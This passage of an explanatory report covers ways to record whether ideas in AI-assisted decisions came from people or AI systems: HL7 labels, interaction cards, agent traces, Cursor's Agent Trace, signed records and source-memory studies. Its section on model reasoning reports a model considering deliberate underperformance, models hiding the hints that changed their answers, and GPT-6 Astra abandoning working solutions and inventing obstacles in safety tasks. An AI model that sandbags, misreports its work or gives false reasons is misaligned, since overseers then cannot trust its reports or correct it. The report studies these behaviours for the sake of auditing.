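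The optional record is much closer to a decision log. It contains the prompt and the human reviewer, and can point to a single entry. It does not separate the person who introduced an idea from the one who worded it, but that may matter less in a clinic, where a diagnosis is right or wrong whoever suggested it. HL7 has also added a field for the certainty of an AI system's inference, whereas the confidence field in a decision log records how sure people are about where an idea came from. A model's inference that a patient has an infection could have high certainty even if nobody is sure whether the model or the doctor suggested it first.

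Chains of AI systems are harder to record. If one system transcribes a phone call, another extracts facts and a third fills in a form, each needs its own record, and the guide does not yet explain how to link those records. According to Health Samurai, Sussdorff's team saves the transcript separately, with its own label and history, before passing it to the next system. The utility would face the same problem if the assistant worked from an automatic transcript of a meeting. An option that seemed to come from the assistant might have come from a person in the room or from a transcription error.

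### Interaction cards in mathematics

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct way to record the exchange of ideas between people and AI. It includes "Human-AI Interaction Cards" for three papers written with the help of Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent for research mathematics. Each card lists the main steps in order, with the people's contributions on one side and the AI's on the other, and links to the full prompts and outputs.

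One card shows people and AI models revising a goal in turn. A person gave Aletheia a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Aletheia solved it. The researchers then proved a more general version and asked for a "meaningful, interesting generalization". Gemini 3 Deep Think, another Google model, proposed one but gave only a rough argument for it. The researchers made the theorem more general still and proved it rigorously. A decision log would record Gemini 3 Deep Think as the source of the intermediate goal, and the researchers' final theorem as derived from that goal.

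The letter grades that Feng and colleagues give the same papers omit most of this history. They use H for primarily human work, C for collaboration and A for essentially autonomous work by AI. They gave one paper an A because Aletheia produced all of its mathematics, although people had posed the questions. They would give an H to research in which an AI system led people to the key idea but made no mathematical contribution of its own, even if the research might not have happened without the AI.

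These rules are reasonable for giving credit for proofs, which is what Feng and colleagues wanted. They work badly for problem framing, because the A grade does not reflect who set the goal and the H grade does not reflect what prompted an idea. The engineer's plan to close the pumping station might well get an H, and the record would then omit the assistant's backup pipe.

The cards are easy to read because the exchanges were short, with six steps at most. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that other collaborations may not fit the template, and suggest that authors publish at least the prompts and outputs containing the essential new ideas. Two weeks of revisions to a briefing would not fit on one card either, but a separate card for each disputed element might work.

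| | HL7 label | HL7 optional record | Interaction card | Decision log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | An item, or parts of it | An item, or parts of it | A main step in the work | A framing element |
| Who introduced the idea | No | No | Usually | Yes |
| Who accepted it | No | A reviewer, if there was one | No | Yes |
| Rejected options | No | No | No | Yes |
| Who fills it in | Software | Software | The paper's authors | Staff, with help from software |

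Few mathematicians report that AI helped them choose or formulate a problem. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, collected 32,944 mathematics papers posted online between 1 March and 20 August 2026. Authors disclosed using AI in 3,575 of them. They said AI had helped construct proofs in 1,225 papers and formulate the problem in 146, about 4% of those with a disclosure. A language model sorted the disclosures, and volunteers were still checking a sample by hand.

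AI may contribute less to choosing what to prove than to proving it. But authors may also not think to disclose a chance suggestion about what to prove, especially when journals and colleagues mostly ask about proofs and writing. The counts cannot separate these explanations, because Jin and colleagues could see only what authors chose to report. A form with a line for the goal would at least prompt authors to report such suggestions.

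### People stop filling in the form

The best-known objection to a log like this is that staff will abandon it. In *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects* (2023), Buchgeher and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for short records of decisions that programmers chose to keep for their own use. They found that more projects were adopting such records every year. But about half of the projects with any records had only one to five, which suggests that many teams tried the idea and gave it up. Nunes and colleagues also warned that requiring people to document decisions could be intrusive if handled naively.

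Some teams have kept recording their decisions. A group at the computer company NCR used a plain-text version of IBIS on a software project in the late 1980s, and staff who reviewed the notes found design errors that the team had missed. The notes therefore helped the people who wrote them while the project was still running. In 1988 the computer scientist Jonathan Grudin argued that shared office software commonly fails when one person does the extra work and someone else benefits.

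A log kept only for a future investigator has this fault. The asset manager would fill it in, but the benefit would go to an investigator she may never meet, possibly one examining her own work. The utility could make the log more useful to her by using it before the decision. If the operations director reads the seven entries when she approves the options, she can ask about the leaks then, and the asset manager may not have to rewrite the briefing after the board asks about them.

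Keeping the log also takes less work if people do it during the job. At three minutes an entry, the pumping station's log would take less than half an hour of a two-week job. Reconstructing the same entries a year later could take days, and several would probably have to be marked "unknown".

### Disclosure can cost trust

Staff may also fill in the log falsely. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people had less trust in someone who disclosed using AI than in someone who did not. An engineer who expects to lose trust this way has a reason to write her own name under "introduced by" instead of the AI's. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (Fang, Wen and Lee, 2026) reviews studies in which writers acknowledged help from AI less readily than help from a person, and in which students altered the style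 of AI text to hide where it came from.

Fang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 727 people judged whether a writer should disclose AI use in various invented situations. People who took the reader's side were more likely to call disclosure necessary than those who took the writer's. When the writer let the AI take the lead, disclosure seemed more necessary to those on the reader's side and less necessary to those on the writer's. The texts were things like job applications, tutorials and stories, so the study is only indirect evidence about board briefings. If the same is true in organisations, though, staff will be least inclined to report the elements that an assistant introduced unprompted, which are the ones a board has most reason to ask about.

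Participants also thought disclosure was more necessary when AI text went directly into the final version. The engineer replaced the assistant's word "contamination" with her own phrase, so she might sincerely feel she had nothing to disclose, even though the assistant had introduced the idea. A form with only a field for whether she had "used AI text" would encourage that mistake. Separate fields for who introduced an element and who worded it make it less likely.

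False entries can overstate AI's role as well as understate it. Feng and colleagues observe that mathematicians have an incentive to exaggerate AI's part in their work because doing so brings them publicity. A manager who has just bought an expensive AI assistant for the whole company might also feel pressure to exaggerate its role. An auditor should therefore find out what an organisation's staff stand to gain before deciding which entries to doubt.

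The decision log has an advantage over an AI label here because every element gets an entry, including those that people introduced, so writing "AI assistant" in a field does not single out the staff who used AI. Nobody seems to have tested whether this reduces the loss of trust. The log would probably help more if the utility also kept it out of staff appraisals.

### Automatic capture, spot checks and shorter logs

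Software can do part of the recording. If staff and the assistant edit one shared document, the program can fill in the text, the time, a link to the chat and the name of whoever typed the words. The doctors in Germany do little more than approve an entry, and their software does the rest. Automatic capture also leaves less room for false entries, at least while people work inside the system. It misses conversations in the corridor and chatbots used on private phones, and someone still has to interpret even a complete trace of an agent's activity to work out who introduced an option.

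A language model could draft the remaining fields from the chat, much as CoTrace assigns requirements to users and assistants. Correcting a draft is quicker than writing one, but tired staff may approve it without reading it. The utility would then have a record, signed by a person, of the model's unchecked opinion about which ideas came from the AI. Staff should at least fill in "adopted by" themselves, because that field records something they did.

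Spot checks help more with honesty than with workload. A reviewer could pick entries at random and compare them with the saved chats, emails and minutes. If five out of 50 entries are wrong, the error rate for the whole log is probably between 3% and 22%, so an investigator would know roughly how far to rely on it.

Checking only a small share of entries is a weak deterrent to lying. Suppose an honest entry would do someone harm *c* through lost trust, and being caught in a false one would do them harm *F*. If *p* is the chance of a check and *d* the chance that the check uncovers the truth, the person gains by lying whenever *c* is greater than *p* × *d* × *F*. If one entry in ten is checked and a check uncovers the truth half the time, being caught would have to be more than 20 times as harmful as an honest entry to deter lying. Schilke and Reimann found that exposure by someone else damages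 trust more than disclosure does, but it is unlikely to be 20 times worse. Saving the chats raises *d*, and treating AI suggestions as ordinary lowers *c*. Either is likely to work better than threatening a larger penalty.

Random sampling is a bad way to choose which decisions to log. An investigator needs the record of the decision that went wrong, and a one-in-ten sample would miss it nine times out of ten.

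It makes more sense to keep logs only for consequential decisions, as long as each of those logs covers every element of the decision. The utility could require a full log for any project that exceeds a certain cost or would be hard to reverse, and none for routine repairs. A new pumping station would clearly need one. If staff logged only the elements of that project they considered important, they would save a few minutes but lose some of the most useful entries. The asset manager, for example, would probably not have thought the leaks worth recording, because she had deleted them as another department's business.

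## What do agent traces show about goals and options?

An agent trace would keep the assistant's suggestion to mend the leaks even if the asset manager didn't think it was worth recording. But the trace logs messages and actions and doesn't list goals and options separately, so a reader has to find them in the text.

### Inside a trace

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for logging what software does. Its conventions for generative AI list what a program should log when it calls a model or runs an agent. The basic unit is a span, which describes one operation and how long it took. Spans can contain other spans. When the utility's assistant drafts a briefing, one span might cover the whole job and contain a smaller span for each request to the model and each use of a tool, such as a search of the maintenance reports.

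OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists fields for the agent's name and version, the conversation ID, the model requested and the model that replied. Three more fields hold the text of the system instructions, the chat history sent to the model, and the model's reply.

Each message in the history has a role, usually "system", "user", "assistant" or "tool". In an example from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a question about the weather in Paris has the role "user". The model's reply has the role "assistant" and contains a tool call with the name of a weather program and the location "Paris". The program's output goes back to the model in a message with the role "tool".

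All three text fields are optional, and programs should leave them out unless someone turns them on. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain sensitive personal information. A default trace of the pumping station job might therefore show that the assistant searched the reports twice on 3 March, but not that it suggested mending the leaks. Even when the text is recorded, the logging software may let users filter or shorten it.

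The utility may also lack access to some of the text. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent's inputs come from several places, including the task, the software around the model and the model's provider. This can make it hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent received. If the provider's standing instructions required the assistant always to offer a cheap option, the utility's trace might contain that option but not the instruction.

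The conventions are also still changing. The database company Greptime (2026) explains that version 1.37 replaced separate log entries for each message with lists of messages, because long conversations produced too many entries and searching them was painful. OpenTelemetry tells existing tools not to switch to the newer format by default, so two programs in one office can both follow the conventions and store the same conversation differently. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported that the project moved the AI conventions to their own repository in June 2026. According to the AI infrastructure company TrueFoundry, that repository had no official release by 21 August.

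None of the fields is for a goal or an option. *Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation* (Krishnachaitanyakc, 2026), a proposal from April 2026, comes fairly close by adding a "plan" operation. Planning would get its own span because it has its own duration and can fail separately. But the proposal adds no new fields, so the span would show, for example, that the agent planned for eight seconds, but not which options it considered.

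### A role records a channel

In its documentation, the log-storage company Axiom accurately describes user messages as messages that users send to the model, but people often send text they did not write.

Suppose the utility's next project is to replace a water main under a road. An engineer asks a chatbot on her phone for a list of risks, pastes the reply into the utility's assistant and asks for a briefing. One of the risks is damage to nearby gas pipes. In the assistant's trace, this risk first appears in a message with the role "user", so a reader will probably credit the engineer, although the chatbot introduced it.

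The assistant then gives part of the job to a second agent and tells it to compare only the options that keep the road open, a restriction nobody at the utility asked for. The second agent receives the instruction with the role "user", so in its log a goal that the assistant introduced looks like one set by a person.

| Role | What it marks | Who may have supplied the ideas |
|---|---|---|
| System | Standing instructions | The developer, the utility's IT staff, or an AI system that helped them write the instructions |
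| User | A request to the model | The person typing, another chatbot, the writer of a pasted document, or a coordinating agent |
| Assistant | The model's reply | The model, or a person whose idea it repeats |
| Tool | The result from a program | The writer of a retrieved report, a database, or another model |

A complete trace can clear up the confusion about the road. If it contains both agents' spans, the second agent's span sits inside the assistant's, so a reader can follow it upwards to see which agent sent the instruction. The confusion about the gas pipes is harder to resolve, because the trace doesn't include the chat on the engineer's phone.

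### Cursor's Agent Trace

In January 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, published a format for recording who wrote each part of a program. Its name, Agent Trace, is confusing, because the format does not log an agent's steps. It attaches a label and a link to lines of text, and the steps stay in the linked conversation. These are the fields in Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026):

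| Field | Contents | Use in tracing a framing element |
|---|---|---|
| Version, identifier and time | The version of the format, the record's own number, and when the tool made it | Dates the record, not the idea |
| Revision | The saved version of the project that the record describes | Finds the text as it stood then |
| Tool | The software that made the record | Helps to judge how reliable the record is |
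| File and line range | The lines that the record covers | Finds the wording |
| Contributor | "Human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown", with the model's name if known | Shows who produced the words |
| Conversation link | The web address of the chat that produced the lines | The best place to look for a goal |
| Related links | Addresses of the session or the prompt | Can lead straight to the request |
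| Content hash | A short fingerprint calculated from the lines | Finds the same lines after someone moves them |
| Metadata | Anything else, such as a confidence score | Could hold an identifier for a goal or option |

Many of these fields are optional, including the contributor and the conversation link. Cursor's shortest example of a valid record marks lines 1–50 of a file as "ai" and has no link to a conversation. A reader can tell that AI produced those lines but can't find out what anyone asked for.

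Cursor says the format is not meant to track legal ownership, assess the quality of contributions, or trace which training data influenced the AI's output. It also doesn't specify how to store the records or what to do when programmers merge two versions of a file.

A content hash stays the same if someone moves the lines to another file, but changes if they edit even one character. Tracking individual words through many edits requires other methods.

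### What "mixed" loses

Cursor defines "mixed" as AI output that a person edited, or human work that an AI edited, so the label doesn't show which of them supplied a framing element. A line proposing to close the old pumping station is "mixed" if the assistant suggested the closure and the engineer shortened the sentence, or if the engineer suggested it and the assistant tidied her grammar. The label also doesn't distinguish a changed comma from a complete rewrite.

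A reader can sometimes recover the order of edits from earlier records. If one version of the line is labeled "ai" and the next is labeled "mixed", a person probably edited the AI's words. This works only if someone saved a version between the two edits. In a shared document that saves once an hour, the first record may already be labeled "mixed".

The label "human" can also mislead. It applies to code that a person wrote directly, so if the engineer retypes the assistant's list of risks, every line is labeled "human".

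The reader has to open the linked conversation to look for a goal. Suppose an AI agent writes the software that controls the new pumps, and one line raises an alarm when an interruption approaches six hours. Agent Trace would label the line "ai". The conversation might show that the engineer had asked for six hours, which makes her the origin of that number in the decision about the alarm. But she took it from the board's briefing, where the assistant had added it. No record in the software project covers the briefing, so the reader would also need the briefing's decision log.

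The format could work for a briefing if the utility kept the briefing as a text file with saved versions, as programmers do with code. But text files often store a whole paragraph as one line. If the assistant changed one word in the engineer's paragraph, the format could label the whole paragraph "mixed", including any options the assistant never touched.

Few organisations seem to use Agent Trace so far. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) reported "early signals of adoption" in April, including support from the coding agents Cline and OpenCode and an implementation called Git AI. It recommended that teams assess tools that use the format, but did not recommend that everyone adopt it. Cursor's specification was still at version 0.1.0 on 22 November 2026.

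### Linking one step to the next

PROV-AGENT, which Renan Souza and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory published in 2025, connects the steps more fully. It extends the W3C's PROV model with terms for AI agents, prompts, model calls, responses and tools. They designed it for scientific work in which agents, simulations and instruments pass data to one another, sometimes between sites. An investigator can follow the links from a bad result back to the response where the error began.

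In the water main case, a PROV-AGENT record could link the second agent's prompt to the response in which the assistant first wrote that the road must stay open. But these records normally link whole prompts and responses, so someone would have to divide a response containing three options before each option could be traced separately. The pasted list of risks would appear as a prompt with no link to an earlier source.

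In *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) propose a standard for storing an agent's conversations so that tampering is visible. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets standards for the internet. They published it in February and revised it in August. A record in their format can contain messages, tool calls and results, the model's reasoning, and events such as a change of permissions. It can also show who wrote which lines of a file, using Agent Trace's four labels. They had not tried this authorship feature on real data when they published the first version.

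The draft is unusually clear about roles. Birkholz and colleagues define "user" as input from a human or an "upstream agent", so a careful reader at least knows not to assume that a person wrote it. A related IETF draft would put the conversation inside a format that can already identify participants. According to the slides for that proposal, a single list of parties would cover every human and agent. The list could show that the assistant sent the instruction about the road, but it would still show the engineer as the sender of the pasted risks.

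Agents log much less than these formats allow. For an early draft of *Verifiable Agent Conversations*, Birkholz and Heldt (2026) examined 1,452 sessions from five coding agents. All five agents' logs distinguished "user" from "assistant", but only three gave entries explicit identifiers, and only two linked a message to the one before it. Cursor's logs had no times, identifiers or model names. All the sessions involved fixing security flaws, and the agents may have changed since February.

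### What a signature proves

The draft uses digital signatures to make tampering visible. The signer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the record, and anyone can check that signature with the matching public key. The check fails if even one character of the record changes afterwards.

In their draft, Birkholz and colleagues say that a valid signature shows that the holder of the key produced the record, but does not guarantee that its contents are true. Slides for an IETF meeting made a stronger claim, promising "cryptographic proof" that the record matches what the agent did. Nobody can detect a change made before signing. An agent that controls its own recording can leave entries out or falsify them, so the format names the recording tool separately from the agent. Readers must also trust the signer for the times in the record, unless an outside service confirms them.

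Signing a trace does not correct misleading labels in it. If the utility signs the trace of the water main project, the record will be valid, but the list from the engineer's phone will still have the role "user".

Signatures are useful in a different kind of dispute, over whether someone altered the trace later. Suppose the water main bursts, and the utility produces a trace in which the assistant warned about old joints and a contractor removed the warning. The contractor might suspect that someone added the warning after the burst. A signature with an independent timestamp from before the burst would show that the warning was already in the trace.

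| | OpenTelemetry | Agent Trace | PROV-AGENT | Birkholz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest piece of text with its own label | A message | A range of lines | Usually a prompt or response | A message, or a range of lines |
| Label for the source | Role | Four contributor types | Links to agents and models | Role and four contributor types |
| Protection against later changes | Not part of these conventions | Content hash, optional | Not its purpose | Signature |
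| Field for a goal, option or risk category | No | No | No | No |

### Can investigators believe a model's stated reasons?

Some traces also contain the model's reasoning, the text it writes before its answer. This can reveal options that never reached a person. Kirgis and colleagues note that an agent's intentions often appear there before it acts on them. They cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model considered underperforming on purpose before it gave an honest answer, which anyone who saw only the answer would have missed. Similarly, the model that drafted the pumping station document might have mentioned flooding in its reasoning and then dropped it, which an investigator would want to know.

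It is less certain that the model dropped it for the reason it gave. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The models usually gave other reasons for an answer that the hint had changed.

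Planted hints are an artificial test, and the problem seems to be rarer without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) tested models on pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. A model that answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, must be making up at least one argument to fit its answer. The rate of such contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o mini, a small model, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. These are simple factual questions, though, and a model choosing which risks to list has far more room to justify whatever it chose.

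Later models can also give false reasons in real work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles in some safety research tasks. So if an assistant writes that an option is impossible because the ground is too soft, an investigator should check the ground before accepting that this is why the option was dropped.

A model's written reasoning is still good evidence of which considerations it raised. If the word "flooding" appears there, the model produced it at that point, whatever the cause. But a model can be influenced by something it never mentions. Investigators can test a stated reason by removing it and running the agent again, as with the instructions in the Kiro outage.

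Auditors may not be able to read the reasoning at all. Some providers encrypt it, so Birkholz and colleagues include a field for encrypted reasoning and note that an audit then depends on the provider's cooperation.

### Giving each element an identifier

For a trace to answer a question about framing, each goal, option and risk category needs an identifier and a link to the message that first contained it. The utility could start in the decision log, where each element already has an entry. The link for one risk heading might look like this:

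| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Risk 3 |
| Current text | "Water quality during the works" |
| First message | The assistant's second draft, 4 March, with the conversation and span identifiers |
| Words in that message | "Contamination" |
| Sender's source | Generated by the assistant, after reading a customer's complaint |

The utility can record this without a new standard. Programmers can add their own fields to OpenTelemetry's spans, Agent Trace has a metadata field, and Birkholz and colleagues allow extra fields in every entry.

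The link has to lead to the message that first used "contamination". Programs usually resend the earlier conversation to the model with each new request, so the word may also appear in twenty later spans. In OpenTelemetry's example, the tool call has an identifier but the messages do not, so the link would need to give the span and the message's position in the list, unless the utility's software numbers the messages itself.

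A search for the current heading would also fail, because the engineer reworded it. A search for complaints about water might go too far back, to the customer's complaint, which prompted the heading but does not propose a risk category. Software can suggest the earliest match, but a person should confirm that it is the same element.

The log's entries for rejected elements, such as mending the leaks, also need identifiers and links. Otherwise a reader who starts from the final briefing has no reason to look in the trace for messages about those elements.

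The link can't trace text that a person pastes in from elsewhere. It will lead to the engineer's message about gas pipes, but not to the chat on her phone that she copied from. The utility's software could ask where the text came from whenever someone pastes more than a few lines, while the engineer still has the chat open.

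## Do people remember what came from AI?

If nobody recorded where the list of risks for the water main came from, the utility has to ask the engineer who pasted it. The chief constable in Birmingham gave MPs wrong answers because nobody had told him Copilot had been used. People who have used a chatbot themselves can also give wrong answers that they believe.

### A memory test after a week

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested how well people remember which ideas and sentences they produced with a chatbot. The 184 participants were adults in Britain and the United States, and most used AI tools at least several times a week. Each participant entered five ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic in the oceans, using one to three keywords per idea. They worked alone on half of the problems, but on the rest they had to copy the keywords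 from a chatbot and could delete parts of the pasted text but not type anything new.

Participants then produced one sentence about each of their 40 ideas, again alternating between working alone and using the chatbot. This gave four combinations, because the idea and the sentence could each come from the participant or the chatbot.

About six days later, participants took a memory test they had not been told to expect. They saw 40 of their own sentences and 20 distractors they had never seen, all without the original keywords. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, answered the same question about the sentence itself, and rated their confidence in each answer.

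Participants recognised 87% of their own sentences, but claimed to have worked on about a quarter of the distractors. They named the right source for 65.8% of ideas and 72.8% of sentences, where guessing would have given 50%.

| Idea from | Sentence from | Right about the idea's source | Confidence about the idea (0–100) | Right about the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 85 | 91.5% |
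| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 80 | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80 | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 79 | 89.2% |

These percentages are estimates from a statistical model, and those for sentences are well above the raw average. The differences between rows are therefore better evidence than any single percentage.

When the chatbot supplied the idea and the participant wrote the sentence, participants usually said the idea was their own, so their answers were less accurate than chance. The engineer's case is similar, because the assistant supplied "contamination" and the engineer reworded it.

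### What "95% lower odds" means

In their main results, Zindulka and colleagues compare work done partly with a chatbot to work done entirely without AI. The odds of correctly naming an idea's source were 95% lower when only the idea came from the chatbot and 86% lower when only the sentence did. The odds of correctly naming the sentence's source were 65% and 63% lower, respectively, in those two cases.

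A reader could easily take "95% lower" to mean that people were almost never right. But odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so they have to be converted back:

1. Without AI, people were right about 92.4% of ideas and wrong about 7.6%. The odds were 92.4 ÷ 7.6, or about 12.2.
2. Odds that are 95% lower are 5% of that, and 12.2 × 0.05 is 0.61.
3. To turn odds into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves: 0.61 ÷ 1.61 is 0.38, or 38%.

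Accuracy therefore fell from 92% to 38%, not to 5%. For sentences, the same calculation gives a fall in accuracy from 91.5% to 79% for the 65% drop in odds.

### Confidence is a poor guide

At the end, participants estimated how many sources they had named correctly. Their estimates were on average 12% too high for ideas and 6% too high for sentences, so they were only mildly overconfident. At the rate for ideas, someone with 40 right answers out of 60 would estimate about 45.

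Participants' confidence in individual answers is a bigger problem for an investigator. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence, average confidence was 80 out of 100, but only 38% of the answers were right. Participants were also no more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. When they had worked without AI, they were about 11 points more confident in their right answers.

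### Why people claim ideas they have improved

Psychologists usually explain such mistakes with the source monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out in 1993. According to this theory, people have to infer where an idea came from, because their memory of it is not labelled with its source. They rely on whatever else they remember, such as how the idea looked or sounded, when it came up, and the mental effort of producing it. The engineer will credit the assistant if she remembers seeing "contamination" on her screen, but she may credit herself if she mainly remembers searching for a better phrase.

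People also mistake each other's ideas for their own. In *Elaboration inflation*, Stark and Perfect (2006) had participants think of unusual uses for everyday objects. Participants then imagined some of the ideas, wrote three improvements to others, imagined a third set that another participant had already improved, and did not revisit the rest. A week later, they tried to recall their own original ideas. Only improving ideas led them to claim many that belonged to someone else. Imagining ideas that another participant had improved did not have this effect, so the extra detail in an improved idea cannot be the cause.

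Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, repeated the test with 27 students, who thought of uses for objects such as a brick or a shoe in groups of up to four. Among ideas that nobody had worked on since, 16% of those that students later recalled as their own were someone else's. Among ideas the student had improved, the share was about 36%. In a second experiment, 29 students suggested improvements to their university, their city centre and student life, which is closer to office work. There, the share rose from 27% to about 41% when the student had improved the ideas. It made no difference whether students improved an idea for their own use or for someone over 65, so personal relevance does not seem to be what leads people to claim an idea.

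Perfect and Stark also report from their earlier experiments that paying people to avoid claiming others' ideas as their own did not eliminate the mistake, and that improving the ideas twice produced up to 13 times as many false claims as leaving them alone. The mistake can also happen with a computer. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles, and later made substantially more such errors than participants in an earlier study who had listed examples of a category.

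Turning a chatbot's keywords into a sentence is much like improving another person's idea, so the older finding may explain the 38%. But participants saw only the sentence in the test, and some may have assumed that the idea came from the same source. That assumption would be right when the sources matched and wrong when they differed, which is roughly the pattern in the table. More than half of the participants said that writing style had sometimes helped them decide.

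Zindulka and colleagues answer that people identify AI text by its style only 50–55% of the time, whereas their participants correctly identified the source of 80–90% of the sentences. This is good evidence that participants remembered something about who wrote the sentences, but weaker evidence that they remembered the source of the ideas. A separate model, designed to distinguish memory from guessing, estimated that participants remembered the source of 39% of the ideas they recognised and 62% of the sentences.

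For the utility, the shortcut matters as much as the forgetting, because an engineer who is shown the final briefing by an investigator will see a heading in her own words, the same kind of clue that may have misled the participants.

### Would staff do better at work?

No one seems to have repeated the experiment yet, in a laboratory or a workplace, and the error rate at work could be higher or lower. Participants had to produce 40 ideas in a little over an hour, on problems they had no stake in, while constantly switching between using the chatbot and working alone. Staff who argue for two weeks about closing a pumping station should find it easier to remember who suggested it. But they also have reputations to protect, and an investigator may not ask them until years later. Perfect and Stark report that a longer delay makes people claim more of the ideas they have improved.

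The experiment also did not establish who had each idea. "With AI" meant the participant had pasted the keywords from the chatbot. Someone could have typed "what about a deposit on bottles?", pasted "bottle deposit scheme" from the reply, and later said the idea was their own. That answer would count as wrong, though many people would call it right. The 38% therefore probably understates how well people remember, but nobody can tell by how much without reading the chats. The experiment also does not cover ideas that people come up with on their own after the AI has influenced them.

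Two other recent studies tested whether people remember the content of AI-assisted work. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), people tried to recall the topics of their essays three days later. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), they tried to reproduce their own texts after doing 50 arithmetic problems. The engineer could do well on both tests and still be wrong about who thought of contamination.

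Workplace research mostly relies on what staff report about themselves. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) covered eleven teams in a software organisation but did not check their answers against what they actually did. Its form also had no option for staff who knew the AI policy but didn't follow it.

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared people's accounts of how they used AI with their chat histories, though for personal questions, including ones about careers. The researchers asked 52 people to rank the ways they used AI, then had a language model sort 140,834 messages from those people's chat histories. Only 12 of the 52 had correctly named their most frequent use.

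Most of the errors made people look more independent than they were. When a person's three most frequent uses included one in which the AI supplied the judgement, such as making a decision for them, the person ranked that use near the bottom or left it out in 49% of cases. The figure was 19% for uses in which people asked for help with their own thinking. Some participants may have understood the categories differently from how the model applied them, but 92% agreed afterwards that the analysis described their use accurately. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns people's habits rather than the origin of a particular idea. But it suggests that staff who misreport their use of AI will more often understate its role than overstate it.

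### How much is "it was my idea" worth?

Suppose an investigator thinks the engineer and the assistant are equally likely to have first raised a risk that the engineer later put into words. In the experiment, people who had written the sentence claimed the idea as their own 92% of the time when it was theirs and 62% of the time when it came from the chatbot. If the engineer says the risk was her idea, the probability that she is right is roughly 92 ÷ (92 + 62), or 60%, only slightly higher than the 50% the investigator started with.

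If the engineer instead credits the assistant, the probability that she is right is about 83%, because people seldom credited the chatbot with their own ideas. An investigator can therefore give more weight to staff who credit the AI than to staff who credit themselves. These numbers would change with the workplace and with the engineer's reasons for preferring one answer.

The wording of the question also matters. In *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (2016), people recalling a partner's ideas included some of their own more often than people recalling their own ideas included a partner's. Asking "What did the assistant suggest?" could therefore produce a list that includes the engineer's own suggestions. It is probably safer to go through the goals, options and risks one at a time, and to ask separately who thought of each and who worded it. But this will not remove the problem, since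 Perfect and Stark found that people still claim other people's ideas as their own after improving them, even when asked directly about the source.

Records help people remember what came from AI more than careful questions do. *Reactive Writers* (2026) interviewed people right after they wrote a text with an AI assistant, and showed them a replay of the session so they could comment on particular moments. An investigator could do much the same with a saved chat and the document's editing history. The engineer should still give her unaided account first, because after the replay she may describe what she has just watched instead of what she remembers.

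### Declarations written long afterwards

Organisations often ask for a declaration of AI use when a document is finished, or later. Zindulka and colleagues note that journals may require one for manuscripts drafted before the rule existed. Such a declaration depends on source memory as much as an interview does.

A structured form can remind people of things they would otherwise leave out. In *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026) asked 31 academics to declare the use of AI in one of their papers, first in their own words and then with a form that lists activities such as brainstorming, drafting and coding. The statements written without the form contained an average of 1.9 of the six details that publishers ask for, and those made with the form contained 4.4. The share of statements that specified where in the paper the academics had used AI rose from 16% to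 81%. Everyone used the form second, so some of the improvement may have come from making a second attempt.

One academic first declared using GPT-4o for grammar edits. With the form, they declared that ChatGPT 5.2 had improved the language, drafted or rewritten some of the text and helped with several figures. The second declaration is more complete, but Ahmetoglu and colleagues measured only completeness and did not check either version against the chats. Authors can see from a form that brainstorming counts, but they still have to remember which ideas came from the AI. Only six of the 31 reported any help with ideas, compared with 25 for language. AI may have contributed few ideas to these papers, or the authors may have forgotten that some ideas they later developed themselves had come from AI.

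Asking readers later whether they knew about the AI is also unreliable. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 58.5% of the people who received a text labelled as AI-generated said that no source had been given. A board member who denies having seen an AI label may have missed it.

The utility should therefore treat a late declaration as a recollection. The declaration should give the date the person wrote it and list any chats or drafts they checked. If they checked none, the decision log's confidence field should read "low, from memory", even if the person feels sure.

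## Does attribution survive repeated editing?

The engineer could check a late declaration against the document's editing history instead of relying on memory. But after weeks of changes, the history may show who typed each word without showing whose idea a risk was, and sometimes the idea can no longer be attributed to a single source.

### One risk, five revisions

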